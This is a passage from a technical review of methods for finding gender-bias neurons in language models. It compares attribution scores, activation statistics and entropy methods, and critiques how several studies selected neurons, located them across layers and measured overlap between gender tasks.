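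Yu and Ananiadou solve this by excluding neurons that matter mainly at the opening marker. They then set each of the 150 candidates to zero in turn, measure the effect on gender bias and arithmetic, and keep 50 that affect bias but not arithmetic. Testing all 483,328 feed-forward and attention neurons this way would take too much computation, so they use the static scores as a first filter. As a result, they never run the causal test on neurons that the static scores miss.

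### Why a score for "she" alone selects pronoun neurons

Both integrated gradients and the log-probability score, as these studies use them, measure the effect on a single target word. The probability of "she" rises when the model shifts probability from "he" to "she", but also when it shifts probability from other words to pronouns. A score for "she" alone cannot distinguish these two cases.

Suppose "she" has a probability of 0.15 after some prompt, "he" has 0.05, and all other words together have 0.80. A pronoun neuron adds 1 to the scores of both "she" and "he" before softmax. A gender neuron adds 0.5 to the score of "she" and subtracts 0.5 from the score of "he". The table compares five ways of measuring what each neuron does.

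| Measure | Pronoun neuron | Gender neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in p(she) | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Rise in log p(she) | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Rise in p(she) − p(he) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Rise in log( p(she) / p(he) ) | 0 | 1.00 |
| Size of the change in log p(she), minus size of the change in log p(he) | 0 | −0.15 |

The pronoun neuron ranks above the gender neuron on both measures based on "she" alone. The log ratio of the two probabilities is the only measure on which the pronoun neuron scores zero and the gender neuron scores high.

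A contrastive score, which compares two words, requires little extra work. Integrated gradients are linear, so the score for a difference between two outputs equals the difference between their scores. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) lists this property among the method's axioms. Researchers can therefore score log p(she) and log p(he) separately and subtract, or take the gradient of the difference. With the score of Yu and Ananiadou, the subtraction gives a × (e_she − e_he) · v, the neuron's direct contribution to the choice between the two pronouns.

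Data from Veloso and Schütze suggest that this problem affects their rankings. They set the five highest-scoring neurons in Olmo to zero and counted the kinds of words among the model's top ten predictions after stereotypically gendered nouns. The number of personal pronouns of any gender fell from 308 to 130, while the number of base-form verbs rose from 232 to 344. If the neurons only shifted the balance between "she" and "he", we would expect the total number of pronouns to stay about the same.

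Using prompts of both genders does not separate gender neurons from pronoun neurons if each prompt's only target is its expected word. A pronoun neuron raises "she" in the feminine prompts and "he" in the masculine ones, so it scores high in both. A neuron that always raises "she" relative to "he" scores positive in the feminine prompts and negative in the masculine ones, and these scores partly cancel when averaged. To score high in both, a gender neuron's activation has to change sign with the gender of the subject.

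### Scores for the gap between two groups

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Devil is in the Neurons*, use a score called integrated gap gradients. It has the same form as the score of Dai and colleagues, but it measures a neuron's contribution to the absolute difference between two words' probabilities, |p(d₁) − p(d₂)|, instead of to the probability of one word. For gender, the two words are "female" and "male". The 10,200 prompts combine 17 templates with 600 adjectives, as in "The gender of this lonely person is", followed by a blank. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and FairBERTa, a version of RoBERTa trained to be less biased.

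They found 1.09 gender neurons on average in BERT. The cut-off is a fifth of the highest score, as in Dai and colleagues' work, so an average this close to one means the top neuron usually scored more than five times as high as any other.

They also compared the gap score with single-target scoring, which takes the neurons that ordinary integrated gradients select for either word. They set each method's neurons to zero and tested RoBERTa on StereoSet, a bias benchmark that also measures how often a model prefers a sensible word to an unrelated one. RoBERTa preferred the sensible word in 91.7% of cases before any neurons were removed, 91.4% after they removed the gap-score neurons, and only 30.6% after they removed the single-target neurons. Single-target scoring may have removed more neurons because it combines two lists, which could explain part of the drop. But the size of the drop suggests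 that it also selected many neurons the model needs for ordinary language.

The gap score does not fully remove general neurons. Liu and colleagues call it a logit gap, but their formula uses probabilities, so a neuron that raises the probabilities of both words by the same factor also widens the gap between them. In the example above, the pronoun neuron doubles both probabilities, which widens the gap from 0.10 to 0.20, the same increase the gender neuron produces. Using the difference between log probabilities would give the pronoun neuron a score of zero.

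The absolute value also causes a problem when some prompts favour one gender and some the other. Suppose "he" has 0.15 and "she" has 0.05 in a second prompt, and both neurons behave as before. The pronoun neuron again widens the gap by 0.10. The gender neuron still favours "she", so it now narrows the gap by 0.09, and its average over the two prompts is close to zero. The score is therefore higher for neurons that strengthen whichever word is ahead, including some that favour neither.

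Gamboa and colleagues drop the absolute value and subtract the probability of the less stereotyped answer from that of the more stereotyped one, for example "Women" and "Men" as the first word of "___ are always too sensitive about things". The sign shows whether a neuron strengthens or weakens a stereotype. But the more stereotyped answer is "Women" in some prompts and "Men" in others, so this is not a she-minus-he score, and the scores of a neuron that always favours "Women" can cancel out across prompts. The score also uses probabilities, so general neurons can rank high. Setting the selected neurons to zero lowered accuracy on knowledge questions by about 10 points for Llama and 1.5 for Olmo.

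More than half of the social bias neurons that Liu and colleagues found in BERT are in the last layer. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) warns that in deep models a single neuron in the lower layers tends to have little effect on the output, because later layers transform its contribution and may suppress it. A gradient score can therefore rank a lower-layer neuron low even if many such neurons together determine the gender of the prediction.

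### Comparing sets of male and female words

Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, compare effects on two sets of words, one with "he", "father" and "king" and the other with "she", "mother" and "queen". They avoid testing every neuron on every sentence by first reducing the sentences to a single vector. For the feminine side, they run 2,000 biographies of people in stereotypically female professions through GPT-2 large, and average the final-layer vectors over all words and all texts. They feed this concept vector back into the model in place of a word embedding. For each neuron, they then calculate how the probabilities of the words would change without its contribution, going straight from its layer to the unembedding. With E_F for the score of a female-stereotypical neuron,

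E_F = Σ |Δ log p(female word)| − Σ |Δ log p(male word)|

The highest-scoring neurons are the female-stereotypical ones. To find the male-stereotypical neurons, the method uses a separate male concept vector and reverses the subtraction. GPT-2 large has 184,320 feed-forward neurons, and finding each group takes one test per neuron. Testing every neuron on all 2,000 texts would take about 369 million tests.

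A neuron that affects every gendered word equally scores zero, as it should. But the absolute values discard the direction of each change, so a neuron that raises the log probability of "she" by as much as it lowers that of "he" also scores zero. The gender neuron in the table gets −0.15, because it changes the log probability of "he" slightly more than that of "she". Discarding the direction also means that a neuron that lowers the probability of female words counts as female-stereotypical just as much as one that raises it. The score selects neurons that affect one set of words much more than the other, and can miss those that shift the balance between the two sets most directly.

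The concept vector is also an unusual input for the first layer, which normally receives the embedding of a word. It is an average of final-layer vectors, which the model has already shaped to predict the next word, so the activations it produces may differ from those in real sentences. The top-ranked neurons still affect the model's predictions on real text. Setting the highest-ranked female neuron to zero reduced the share of women's biographies for which the model predicted the right gender from 95% to 14%.

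### The choice of baseline

Even a score based on log( p(she) / p(he) ) can select a neuron that contains no information about the person in the sentence. For example, if the baseline is zero, a neuron that always has an activation of 2 and slightly favours "she" gets a positive score in every prompt. Cao, Chen and colleagues also argue in *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) that zero is not the best baseline, because a neuron with zero activation still carries information.

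The path can instead start from the neuron's activation in the sentence with the opposite gender. In this example, the path would then run from 2 to 2, so the score would be zero. Veloso and Schütze start the path from a prompt with the opposite gender in their circuit analysis, but from an activation of zero when they score single neurons.

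## Finding gender neurons by when they fire

Selection by activation statistics keeps the neurons whose activations differ most between sentences about women and sentences about men. It only requires running the model on these sentences, without computing gradients or choosing a target word such as "she". It doesn't show whether the selected neurons also affect the model's predictions, which requires a separate test.

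### Expert units for "woman" and "man"

In *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2021) define a concept by two sets of 100 to 1,000 sentences each, one with the concept and one without it. They run each sentence through GPT-2 and record each unit's highest output over all word positions. They then use average precision to measure how well this number separates the two sets.

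To calculate average precision, we rank the sentences by the unit's output, highest first. At each sentence that contains the concept, we calculate the share of sentences up to and including that one that contain it, then average these shares. If the order is woman, other, woman, other, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83. A unit scores 1 if its output is higher for every "woman" sentence than for any other sentence. Suau and colleagues call the top-ranked units expert units. They count 414,720 units in GPT-2 large, which has 184,320 feed-forward neurons, so their units must include outputs from other parts of each layer.

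To test the units, they fixed the top k units at their average value in sentences with the concept and let the model write. They used 1,037 prompts built from the templates and professions of Vig and colleagues, and generated 100 continuations for each prompt at each value of k. In GPT-2 medium, a median of about 15 "woman" units was enough to make "she" or "her" as likely as "he" or "his", and about 4 "man" units did the same for "he" or "his". Prompts with a stronger initial bias needed more units. Sixteen prompts needed more than 20 "man" units, and 15 of those were about nurses.

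Fixing the "woman" units may change more than the pronoun. With 30 fixed, the published continuations of "The warrior desired that" include one about being with "her lover" and one about being able to bear children.

Average precision measures how well a unit detects a concept, which only roughly indicates the unit's effect. Suau and colleagues checked their ranking by fixing 30 units at a time. Fixing the top 30 made "he" most likely after "The nurse said that". Lower-ranked groups generally had less effect, but the effect rose again for units ranked 121 to 150. They also found that setting expert units to zero does not remove a concept. A few units can therefore be enough to introduce the concept "woman" without being necessary for it, perhaps because many other units carry the same information.

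The method compares sentences containing the concept "woman" with sentences that lack it, which need not be about men or even people. A unit that responds to any mention of a person could therefore rank high for both "woman" and "man". The method also keeps only a unit's highest output in each sentence, so it misses units that respond to women with strongly negative values. *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2024), which adapts the method to languages, instead averages each unit's output over the words in a sentence. It also keeps the units with the lowest average precision, whose output drops when the language is present.

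### The entropy method

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, count how often a neuron is active and ignore how strongly. They feed a model text in several languages, 100 million tokens of each, and record the share of tokens pₖ at which the neuron is active in language k. They divide these shares by their sum, so that they add up to one, and calculate the entropy of the result:

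LAPE = −Σ p′ₖ log p′ₖ

Language activation probability entropy (LAPE) is low when a neuron's activity is concentrated in one or two languages and highest when the neuron is equally active in all languages. Tang and colleagues keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, if they are active often enough in at least one language. In Llama 2 70B, setting the neurons for one language to zero made the model much worse at predicting text in that language and had little effect on most other languages.

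The same formula works with feminine, masculine and neutral sentences in place of languages, but gender is a harder case. If a neuron is active at 60% of tokens in feminine sentences and 10% in each of the other two sets, its entropy is 0.74, well below the maximum of 1.099 for three categories. But if the shares are 60%, 55% and 55%, the entropy is 1.098, almost the maximum.

Small differences like this are likely, because every word of a French text is French, while a sentence about a woman may have only two or three feminine words. Requiring neurons to be active often makes the problem worse. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) warns that LAPE depends heavily on its thresholds, and for Llama 3.1 8B it requires a neuron to be active on at least 55.4% of tokens, which a neuron active only on words like "she" and "sister" would never reach.

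A low score doesn't mean that a neuron is specific to one category, either. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that a neuron shared by several languages still counts as specific to them if its entropy is low. With three gender categories, a neuron that is equally active in feminine and masculine sentences and never active in neutral ones has an entropy of 0.69. That is lower than the entropy of the first neuron in the example above, even though the shared neuron doesn't distinguish feminine sentences from masculine ones.

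Low entropy also doesn't show what the neuron responds to. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), which uses LAPE, concludes that models encode the script a language is written in more than its structure. Similarly, a neuron selected on feminine text might respond only to the tokens "she" and "her".

### A score for exclusive neurons

You et al. designed their score for the subtler differences between gender categories. They use two sets of sentences, each divided equally into feminine, masculine and neutral. For InclusiveGender, GPT-4o wrote 8,600 sentences per category, each with one term such as "adwoman", "adman" or "advertising executive" and at least one matching pronoun. GCGender has 1,392 sentences per category. Its gendered sentences come from an earlier ChatGPT-generated dataset about people with stereotyped traits, and Llama 3.3 70B rewrote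 these to produce the neutral ones. The rewriting prompt also asked for neutral adjectives, such as "sentimental person" for "emotional woman", so a neuron that seems to respond to neutral gender in GCGender might be responding to the adjectives instead.

For each neuron, they compare the activations in one category g with those in the other two combined, using three measures:

d = (μ_g − μ_rest) / √((σ_g² + σ_rest²) / 2)

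Δ = log( p_g / (1 − p_g) ) − log( p_rest / (1 − p_rest) )

r = (μ_g − μ_rest) / (|μ_rest| + ε)

Here μ is the mean activation, σ² is the variance of the activation, p is the share of tokens with a positive activation, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The first measure, Cohen's d, is the difference between the means in units of the typical spread. The second compares how often the activation is positive, and the third is the difference between the means as a proportion of the mean in the other categories.

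A neuron might have a mean activation of 0.30 in feminine sentences and 0.10 in the rest, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in both. Its activation might be positive at 88% of tokens in feminine sentences and 66% in the rest. Then d is 0.20/0.25 = 0.8, Δ is 1.99 − 0.66 = 1.33, and r is 0.20/0.10 = 2. You et al. normalise the three measures across neurons and combine them into one score. They assign a neuron to the category where it scores highest, if its d is at least 0.5, its Δ at least 0.7 and its share of positive activations at least 8%. The neuron in this example meets all three thresholds and counts as feminine.

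The thresholds prevent a problem with r, which can be very large when the mean in the other categories is close to zero. For example, if the means are 0.010 and 0.001 and the standard deviation is still 0.25, r is about 9 but d is only 0.04.

The threshold for d also excludes some neurons that respond only to feminine words. An ideal detector for the word "she" would have the same positive activation at every "she" and zero everywhere else. If "she" makes up one in 20 tokens in feminine sentences, d is only 0.32, because the many zeros keep the mean low relative to the spread. Such a neuron would have to be active at about 11% of those tokens to reach 0.5. The selected neurons must therefore respond to several feminine words, or also to the words around them.

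### The keep-only test

To see whether the selected neurons affect what the model writes, You and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, to rewrite each test sentence in a feminine, masculine or neutral form. They ran each model first unchanged, then with the target category's neurons active and those assigned to the other two categories switched off. They counted gendered words from fixed lists and divided the counts by the length of the response. If the selection is good, the share of target words should stay the same or rise, and the other two shares should fall.

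You and colleagues compare their score with LAPE and with sNeuron-TST, which comes from *Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer* (2024). sNeuron-TST takes the most active neurons for each of two styles and discards those that are active in both. They report smaller side effects with their score than with either of the other methods. When Llama had to write feminine versions of the InclusiveGender sentences, masking the neurons their score selected raised the share of feminine words from 7.55% to 8.44% and lowered the share of masculine words from 2.60% to 2.27%. With sNeuron-TST, the feminine share fell to 3.18% and the masculine share rose to 6.14%, the opposite of what the masking should do.

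In the summary table, 9 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and target meet the criterion, but the detailed tables support only 7. The summary lists a fall of 0.65 points in feminine words for masculine rewrites by Llama on InclusiveGender, but the detailed figures show a rise from 0.89% to 1.54%. For masculine rewrites by Qwen on GCGender, all three shares rise. All four feminine cases meet the criterion, but only one of the four neutral cases does.

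Some of the rival methods' apparent failures come from longer responses. The table shows Qwen's feminine rewrites on InclusiveGender, and dividing the first column by the second gives the approximate response length.

| Neurons switched off | Feminine words per response | Share of all words | Words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.10 | 7.98% | 26 |
| Selected by sNeuron-TST | 2.27 | 4.18% | 54 |
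| Selected by LAPE | 1.75 | 3.98% | 44 |
| Selected by You and colleagues | 2.18 | 8.15% | 27 |

With the neurons chosen by sNeuron-TST masked, the model wrote slightly more feminine words than before, but their share fell by almost half because the responses were twice as long. Responses were limited to 64 tokens, so the model was probably failing to stop after one sentence. The masking therefore damaged the output in a way that had little to do with gender.

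The criterion also favours methods that change very little. Switching off no neurons would leave every share unchanged and so nearly meet the criterion. For Llama on GCGender, You and colleagues say they found very few neurons, and their published percentages are consistent with a total of only 73. Their tables include no control with the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Such a control would show how much of the stability comes from the small size of the sets.

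The results also depend on the thresholds. For feminine rewrites on GCGender, the default settings raise the share of feminine words by 0.07 points. Raising the threshold for d from 0.5 to 0.7 changes this to −0.01, and lowering the threshold for Δ from 0.7 to 0.5 changes it to −0.07. You et al. call the defaults optimal, but their figures for the defaults are identical to Qwen's main test result, so they seem to have compared thresholds on the same sentences they used for the final evaluation.

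Human ratings are more favourable. Two raters, who did not know which outputs came from the masked model, judged 200 rewrites with masking and 200 without. With masking, the share judged to express the target gender correctly rose from 85.4% to 99.0% for one rater and from 86.9% to 94.4% for the other. The share judged to keep the original meaning rose from 98.0% to 100% for one rater but fell from 93.4% to 85.9% for the other.

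The published examples suggest why the effect was larger in the raters' judgments than in the word counts. Asked for a feminine version of a sentence about a police officer, the unmasked model wrote "The police said she would take care of her duties", and the masked model wrote "policewoman". This adds only one feminine noun but makes the sentence consistent. In the masculine version of a sentence about a chairwoman, however, the masked model wrote "The man" and lost the job title. The raters did not judge outputs from LAPE or sNeuron-TST, so their ratings cannot be used to determine which selection method is best.

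### Neurons that serve both genders

The search for exclusive neurons is biased against neurons whose activation is positive for one gender and negative for the other. For example, a gated neuron would be among the model's most useful gender neurons if its output vector favoured "she" over "he" and its activation were 2 on feminine words and −2 on masculine ones.

LAPE does not detect this difference. Tang and colleagues count a gated neuron as active when its gate value is above zero, but the linear input usually determines the sign of the activation. This neuron's gate is open for both genders, so LAPE counts it as equally active in feminine and masculine sentences. Its entropy across the two categories is therefore at the maximum, and LAPE rejects it. A method that removes overlapping neurons would also discard this neuron if the method measured activity by the gate or by the size of the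 activation.

You et al. score neurons by their signed activations, so they would keep the neuron but label it feminine. Suppose its mean activation is 0.30 in feminine sentences, −0.30 in masculine ones and zero in neutral ones, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in each. Then d is about 1.7 for feminine and −1.7 for masculine. The rule assigns each neuron to only one category, so the masculine set omits a neuron that helps the model write "he". The label is also arbitrary, since an equivalent neuron with the signs of both vectors flipped would count as masculine.

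This also affects the keep-only test. When the target is masculine, the researchers switch off every neuron in the feminine set, including this one, which removes some of the support for "he". They leave it on when the target is feminine. A masculine rewrite could therefore get worse even though the method had correctly found a neuron that matters for gender. A poor selection of neurons could produce the same test result, and the published results do not include how many neurons of this kind the sets contain.

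### Why methods disagree about layers

You et al. find most of their gender neurons near the input, with a sharp peak in the first one to three layers on InclusiveGender. Yu and Ananiadou list gender neurons in layers 11, 14, 18 and 20 of Llama-7B. Veloso and Schütze list shared neurons in layers 23 to 30 of Llama 3.1 and 28 to 31 of Olmo. These models all have about 30 layers, so the three studies find neurons mainly near the beginning, middle and end of the network, respectively.

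One explanation is that the methods find different steps of the same process. Early neurons would detect a gendered word such as "sister", and late neurons would help write the next one, such as "she". Activation statistics cover every word, including the gendered ones, while Veloso and Schütze rank neurons by their contribution to the predicted word. The early-layer result of Vig and colleagues also fits, because they swapped activations at the profession word. *Language-Specific Neurons* gives a similar explanation for languages. In Llama 2 70B, the second layer has about 7,000 language-specific neurons, layers 5 to 47 have only about 100 each, and the last four have more than 1,000 each. Tang and colleagues suggest that the first layers convert each language into a shared representation and the last ones convert it back into words.

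The best controlled evidence comes from Yu and Ananiadou, who ranked the attention heads of Llama-7B in two ways on the same 2,000 sentences. The top 20 heads were mostly in layers 15 to 31 when ranked by their direct contribution to the predicted word, but were spread over all layers when ranked by how much removing each head changed gender bias. Since the model and sentences were the same, the difference must come from the method. Only the second method includes a head's effect on later layers.

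Their four named neurons also come in the expected order, with the query neurons in layers 11 and 14 and the value neurons, which act directly on the predicted word, in layers 18 and 20. But the two roles are not fully separate, because the query neurons' output vectors already favour words such as "herself" or "himself".

In other neurons, the text that activates the neuron is less closely related to the words it promotes. *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024) describes a neuron in layer 19 whose activation is 3.39 after "A woman works as a" and 0.14 after "A man works as a". The words its output vector raises most are all professions. Activation statistics could select it as a feminine neuron, but a score for "she" might not. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) similarly sorts the learned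 features of sparse autoencoders by whether they mainly respond to the input or affect the output.

If the explanation is right, activation statistics should also find some neurons in late layers, because a neuron that helps write "she" is active just before that word even when the model is only reading the sentence. The next table shows the percentage of selected neurons in each group of layers. The last group contains six layers in Llama and two in Qwen.

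| Method, model and dataset | Layers 0–5 | Layers 6–15 | Layers 16–25 | Layers 26+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues, Llama, InclusiveGender | 47.3 | 23.1 | 16.8 | 12.8 |
| You and colleagues, Llama, GCGender | 41.1 | 5.5 | 11.0 | 42.5 |
| You and colleagues, Qwen, InclusiveGender | 78.4 | 8.7 | 2.4 | 10.5 |
| You and colleagues, Qwen, GCGender | 90.8 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| LAPE, Llama, InclusiveGender | 35.2 | 31.4 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
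| LAPE, Llama, GCGender | 40.4 | 27.1 | 14.6 | 17.9 |
| LAPE, Qwen, InclusiveGender | 37.8 | 28.6 | 21.3 | 12.3 |
| LAPE, Qwen, GCGender | 32.4 | 22.8 | 41.9 | 2.8 |

Gender neurons appear in the late layers of both models. In Llama on GCGender, the first six layers and the last six have almost equal shares of the selected neurons, with few in between. In Qwen, the last two layers have 10.5% of the neurons selected on InclusiveGender, more than four times as many as the ten layers before them. This is close to the pattern Tang and colleagues found for languages.

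But detection and writing cannot explain everything in the table. For Qwen on GCGender, LAPE and the exclusivity score both use activation statistics from the same sentences, yet the exclusivity score puts 90.8% of the neurons in the first six layers, while LAPE puts 32.4% there and finds its largest group in layers 16 to 25. Changing only the formula and its thresholds can therefore move the peak from the beginning of the network to the second half. The dataset also matters, since changing it raises the share in Llama's last six layers from 12.8% to 42.5%.

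The way Veloso and Schütze compiled their list may also help explain the late layers in it. They list a neuron only if several tasks share it and its vocabulary projection has a gendered term among its ten highest or ten lowest tokens. The second condition probably favours neurons near the output, because their contributions go through the least further processing before the prediction.

A more direct test would use one model and one scoring method, and keep the word positions separate. For the prompt "The sister is nice, isn't", researchers could compare feminine and masculine versions at the noun and at "isn't", just before the pronoun. If early neurons detect gender and late ones write it, the largest differences should be in early layers at the noun and in late layers at "isn't". You et al. average over all positions, so their results cannot show whether this happens.

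## Which neurons are shared across gender tasks

Most studies of gender neurons use one kind of prediction, such as the pronoun after a profession, so they can't show whether the same neurons matter for other kinds of prediction. To find out, Veloso and Schütze created 20 gender tasks, ranked the neurons for each task with integrated gradients, and compared the top 100 neurons of every pair of tasks.

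### The tasks in GKnow

Each task in GKnow combines one kind of assumption with one kind of prediction. Each can be a pronoun, a gender word, a name, a factually gendered noun or a stereotypically gendered term, giving 25 combinations. Veloso and Schütze leave out the five in which the assumption and the prediction are the same kind. The table gives a sample prompt for each of the other 20, with the expected word after the arrow.

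| Assumption | Predicting a pronoun | Predicting a gender word | Predicting a name | Predicting a factual noun | Predicting a stereotypical term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | – | She identifies as → female | Her name is → Mary | She is a → mother | She is a → nurse |
| Gender word | The woman is nice, isn't → she | – | The woman is called → Mary | The woman is the → sister | The woman is a → nurse |
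| Name | Mary is nice, isn't → she | Mary identifies as → female | – | Mary is a → mother | Mary is a → nurse |
| Factual noun | The sister is nice, isn't → she | The sister identifies as → female | The sister's name is → Mary | – | The sister is a → nurse |
| Stereotypical term | The nurse is nice, isn't → she | The nurse identifies as → female | The nurse's name is → Mary | The nurse is a → mother | – |

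A task counts as stereotypical if its assumption or its prediction is stereotypical, which is true of eight of the 20 tasks. The gender words to predict are "female", "male", "woman" and "man", while "girl" and "lady" count as factual nouns. There are ten feminine and ten masculine names, about 100 factual nouns, 40 stereotypical occupations, and 62 stereotypical adjectives such as "nurturing".

The dataset's prompts are more varied than these samples. For pronouns, Veloso and Schütze took 11 templates from earlier work and added 30 tag questions, which end in phrases like "isn't she". For gender words, they used questions such as "The gender of the nurturing person is? Answer:".

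The full dataset has 91,490 prompts, which would take too long to process, so the study used a sample of 6,992, with 6,294 for finding the neurons and 698 for testing. The se
sample has a limited number of prompts per task, since some tasks allow many more word combinations than others. The models are Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 7B.

### Overlap between tasks

Two tasks have more neurons in common if the model has to predict the same kind of word in both. Veloso and Schütze published the overlap for all 190 pairs of tasks, with 100 neurons listed for each task. Two tasks share an average of 35 neurons in Llama and 62 in Olmo when the predicted words are of the same kind, compared with 10 and 27 when they are of different kinds.

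The kind of assumption has little effect on how many neurons two tasks share. Among pairs of tasks with different predictions, those with the same assumption share an average of 10.3 neurons in Llama and 27.9 in Olmo, while those with different assumptions share 9.8 and 26.3. For example, "Mary is nice, isn't" and "Mary is a" (expected word "mother") are both about Mary, but the lists for these two tasks share only 6 neurons in Llama. The lists for pronouns after names and pronouns after stereotypical terms share 42.

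This may result from where the method scores neurons. If Veloso and Schütze, like Dai and colleagues, score them only at the position where the model predicts the word, the lists mostly contain neurons that help produce the word. Different tasks could still share neurons that detect the subject's gender earlier in the sentence.

The next table shows the average overlap for each kind of predicted word, both with tasks that predict the same kind and with all others.

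| Predicted word | Number of target words | Llama, same kind | Llama, other kinds | Olmo, same kind | Olmo, other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | 2 | 52 | 7 | 83 | 22 |
| Gender word | 4 | 30 | 11 | 56 | 27 |
| Name | 20 | 51 | 10 | 65 | 25 |
| Factual noun | about 100 | 15 | 10 | 54 | 29 |
| Stereotypical term | about 100 | 28 | 11 | 52 | 29 |

Some of the overlap is unsurprising, because tasks that predict the same kind of word have the same target words. For example, a neuron that raises both "she" and "he" in any sentence would be on all four pronoun lists.

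Veloso and Schütze consider the lists for names, factual nouns and stereotypical terms, which cover 12 of the 20 tasks, less reliable because the expected answers have low probabilities. In Llama, the expected factual noun has an average probability of at most 0.0003, and the expected stereotypical term at most 0.0008. They considered raising the probabilities by offering a choice between two answers, but the order of the options influenced the results too much. When they asked Olmo whether doctors are typically "men or women", its most likely answer was "male", and when they asked about "women or men", it was "women".

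Tasks that predict factual nouns in Llama share only 15 neurons with each other, slightly more than the 10 they share with other tasks. Noisy rankings could explain this, because they can make two lists differ even when the model uses the same neurons for both tasks. But a low probability doesn't always produce a noisy list, since the name tasks in Llama share 51 neurons on average.

The main pattern also holds for the eight tasks with higher probabilities, which predict pronouns or gender words. A pronoun task and a gender-word task share 5 to 12 neurons in Llama and 20 to 28 in Olmo, far fewer than two tasks of the same kind usually share.

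### Factual and stereotypical subjects

Veloso and Schütze also find a high overlap between the neurons for factual subjects, such as "sister", and stereotypical ones, such as "nurse", which they see as support for their view that the model entangles gender bias with factual gender. The overlap is 70 in Llama and 84 in Olmo when the model predicts a pronoun, 57 and 76 for a gender word, and 73 and 72 for a name. When the predicted words are of different kinds, it drops to 4–15 in Llama and 18–32 in Olmo.

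When the kind of predicted word is the same, factual and stereotypical subjects overlap more than any other pair of subjects in Llama, for all three kinds of prediction. In Olmo, this is true only when it predicts gender words. When Olmo predicts pronouns, the lists for factual nouns and stereotypical terms share 84 neurons, which is not unusually high, since the list for gender-word subjects such as "woman" shares 90 neurons with the factual list and 88 with the stereotypical list.

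The gap is widest for gender words in Llama, where factual and stereotypical subjects share 57 neurons and the other pairs share 22 to 28. The templates may explain part of this gap. Two of the four contain a question about a group, as in "Usually, what gender are nurses? They are typically". These templates work with "nurses" or "sisters" but not with "Mary" or "she". If only the noun tasks use them, that alone would make those tasks' neuron lists overlap more.

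The results suggest that neither model has a largely separate set of neurons for writing "she" after "nurse". It is less clear whether the same neurons recognise "nurse" as stereotypically female and "sister" as female by definition, because the neuron lists may not cover that step.

### Ten shared neurons

Veloso and Schütze list ten shared neurons, five in each model, that have a gendered term among the ten tokens their output vector raises or lowers most. Eight are shared only by tasks that predict the same kind of word. The label L28N8701 means neuron 8701 in layer 28.

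| Tasks that share the neuron | Olmo | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| All four pronoun tasks | L28N8701, L30N5440 | L28N2183, L30N6390, L30N13342 |
| All four name tasks | L30N10936 | L23N13431, L24N12384 |
| All four pronoun tasks, and factual nouns after names | L31N8077 | none |
| Pronouns after names, factual nouns and stereotypical terms, and gender words after names and factual nouns | L29N6458 | none |

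Only two neurons, L31N8077 and L29N6458, matter for more than one kind of prediction, and both are in Olmo. They are the best candidates for neurons that affect gender predictions more generally, and their output vectors involve feminine words. But L31N8077 is on only one of the four lists for factual nouns, and those lists are among the less reliable ones.

L29N6458 is missing from the list for prompts where a pronoun follows a gender word, such as "The woman is nice, isn't". This is odd because its output vector raises "she" and lowers "he". It may have narrowly missed the top 100, or it may have little effect in these prompts. The lists don't show which, because they omit every neuron outside the top 100, whether it ranked 101st or 100,000th.

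These ten neurons are examples, and there must be many more shared neurons. Of Olmo's top 100 neurons for pronouns after gender words, 10 are missing from the list for factual nouns, 12 from the list for stereotypical terms and 22 from the list for names. That is at most 44 different neurons, so at least 56 are on all four pronoun lists, and only three of those are among the ten examples.

Every pair of tasks in Llama shares at least two neurons, so Llama must also have neurons that matter for different kinds of prediction, although none of its five example neurons do. The largest overlap between different kinds of prediction is 20 neurons, for factual nouns and stereotypical terms after a gender word. These two tasks also have similar prompts ("The woman is the" and "The woman is a").

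We don't know why these neurons are missing from the examples. Veloso and Schütze may have chosen others, or the neurons may not have a gendered term among their top or bottom ten tokens. In the second case, the neurons shared most widely across gender tasks would be those with the least visible connection to gender. We could tell which explanation is right from a full list of shared neurons, including those without gendered terms.

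### Overlap expected by chance

Even the smallest overlaps are far above chance. Llama has 32 × 14,336 = 458,752 feed-forward neurons. If we choose two sets of 100 at random, each neuron in the second set has a probability of 100/458,752 of also being in the first, so the expected overlap is

100 × 100 / 458,752 ≈ 0.02

Two random sets would share a neuron only about once in 46 attempts. Tasks with different predictions share 10 neurons on average, about 450 times the number expected by chance.

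This calculation assumes that every neuron is equally likely to be on a list, so it underestimates the overlap expected by chance if important neurons are concentrated in a few layers. But even if all the neurons on both lists came from the same layer, the expected overlap would be only 100 × 100 / 14,336, or about 0.7 neurons.

The lists overlap more than chance would predict, but gender might not be the reason. In all 20 tasks, the model continues an English sentence about a person, and the score multiplies a neuron's activation by its effect on the expected word. A neuron with a large activation in almost every sentence could rank high in many tasks, whether or not they involve gender.

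### General neurons

Yu and Ananiadou found neurons like this in Llama-7B using 1,000 prompts about gender stereotypes. The prompts came from their CommonWords dataset, which has 100 words in each of five categories: traits, actions, professions, hobbies and colours. They averaged each neuron's importance over all 1,000 prompts and selected the highest-scoring neurons. They then counted how often these neurons were among the top 300 for individual prompts.

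Yu and Ananiadou found that the ten neurons with the highest average scores were in the top 300 for more than 60% of the prompts. The rate gradually fell to 30% as they selected more neurons. A randomly chosen neuron would be in the top 300 less than 0.1% of the time. The test is slightly circular, because it uses the same prompts to select the neurons and to calculate these rates, but this can't explain such a large difference. Yu and Ananiadou conclude that different cases of gender bias share a small set of important neurons.

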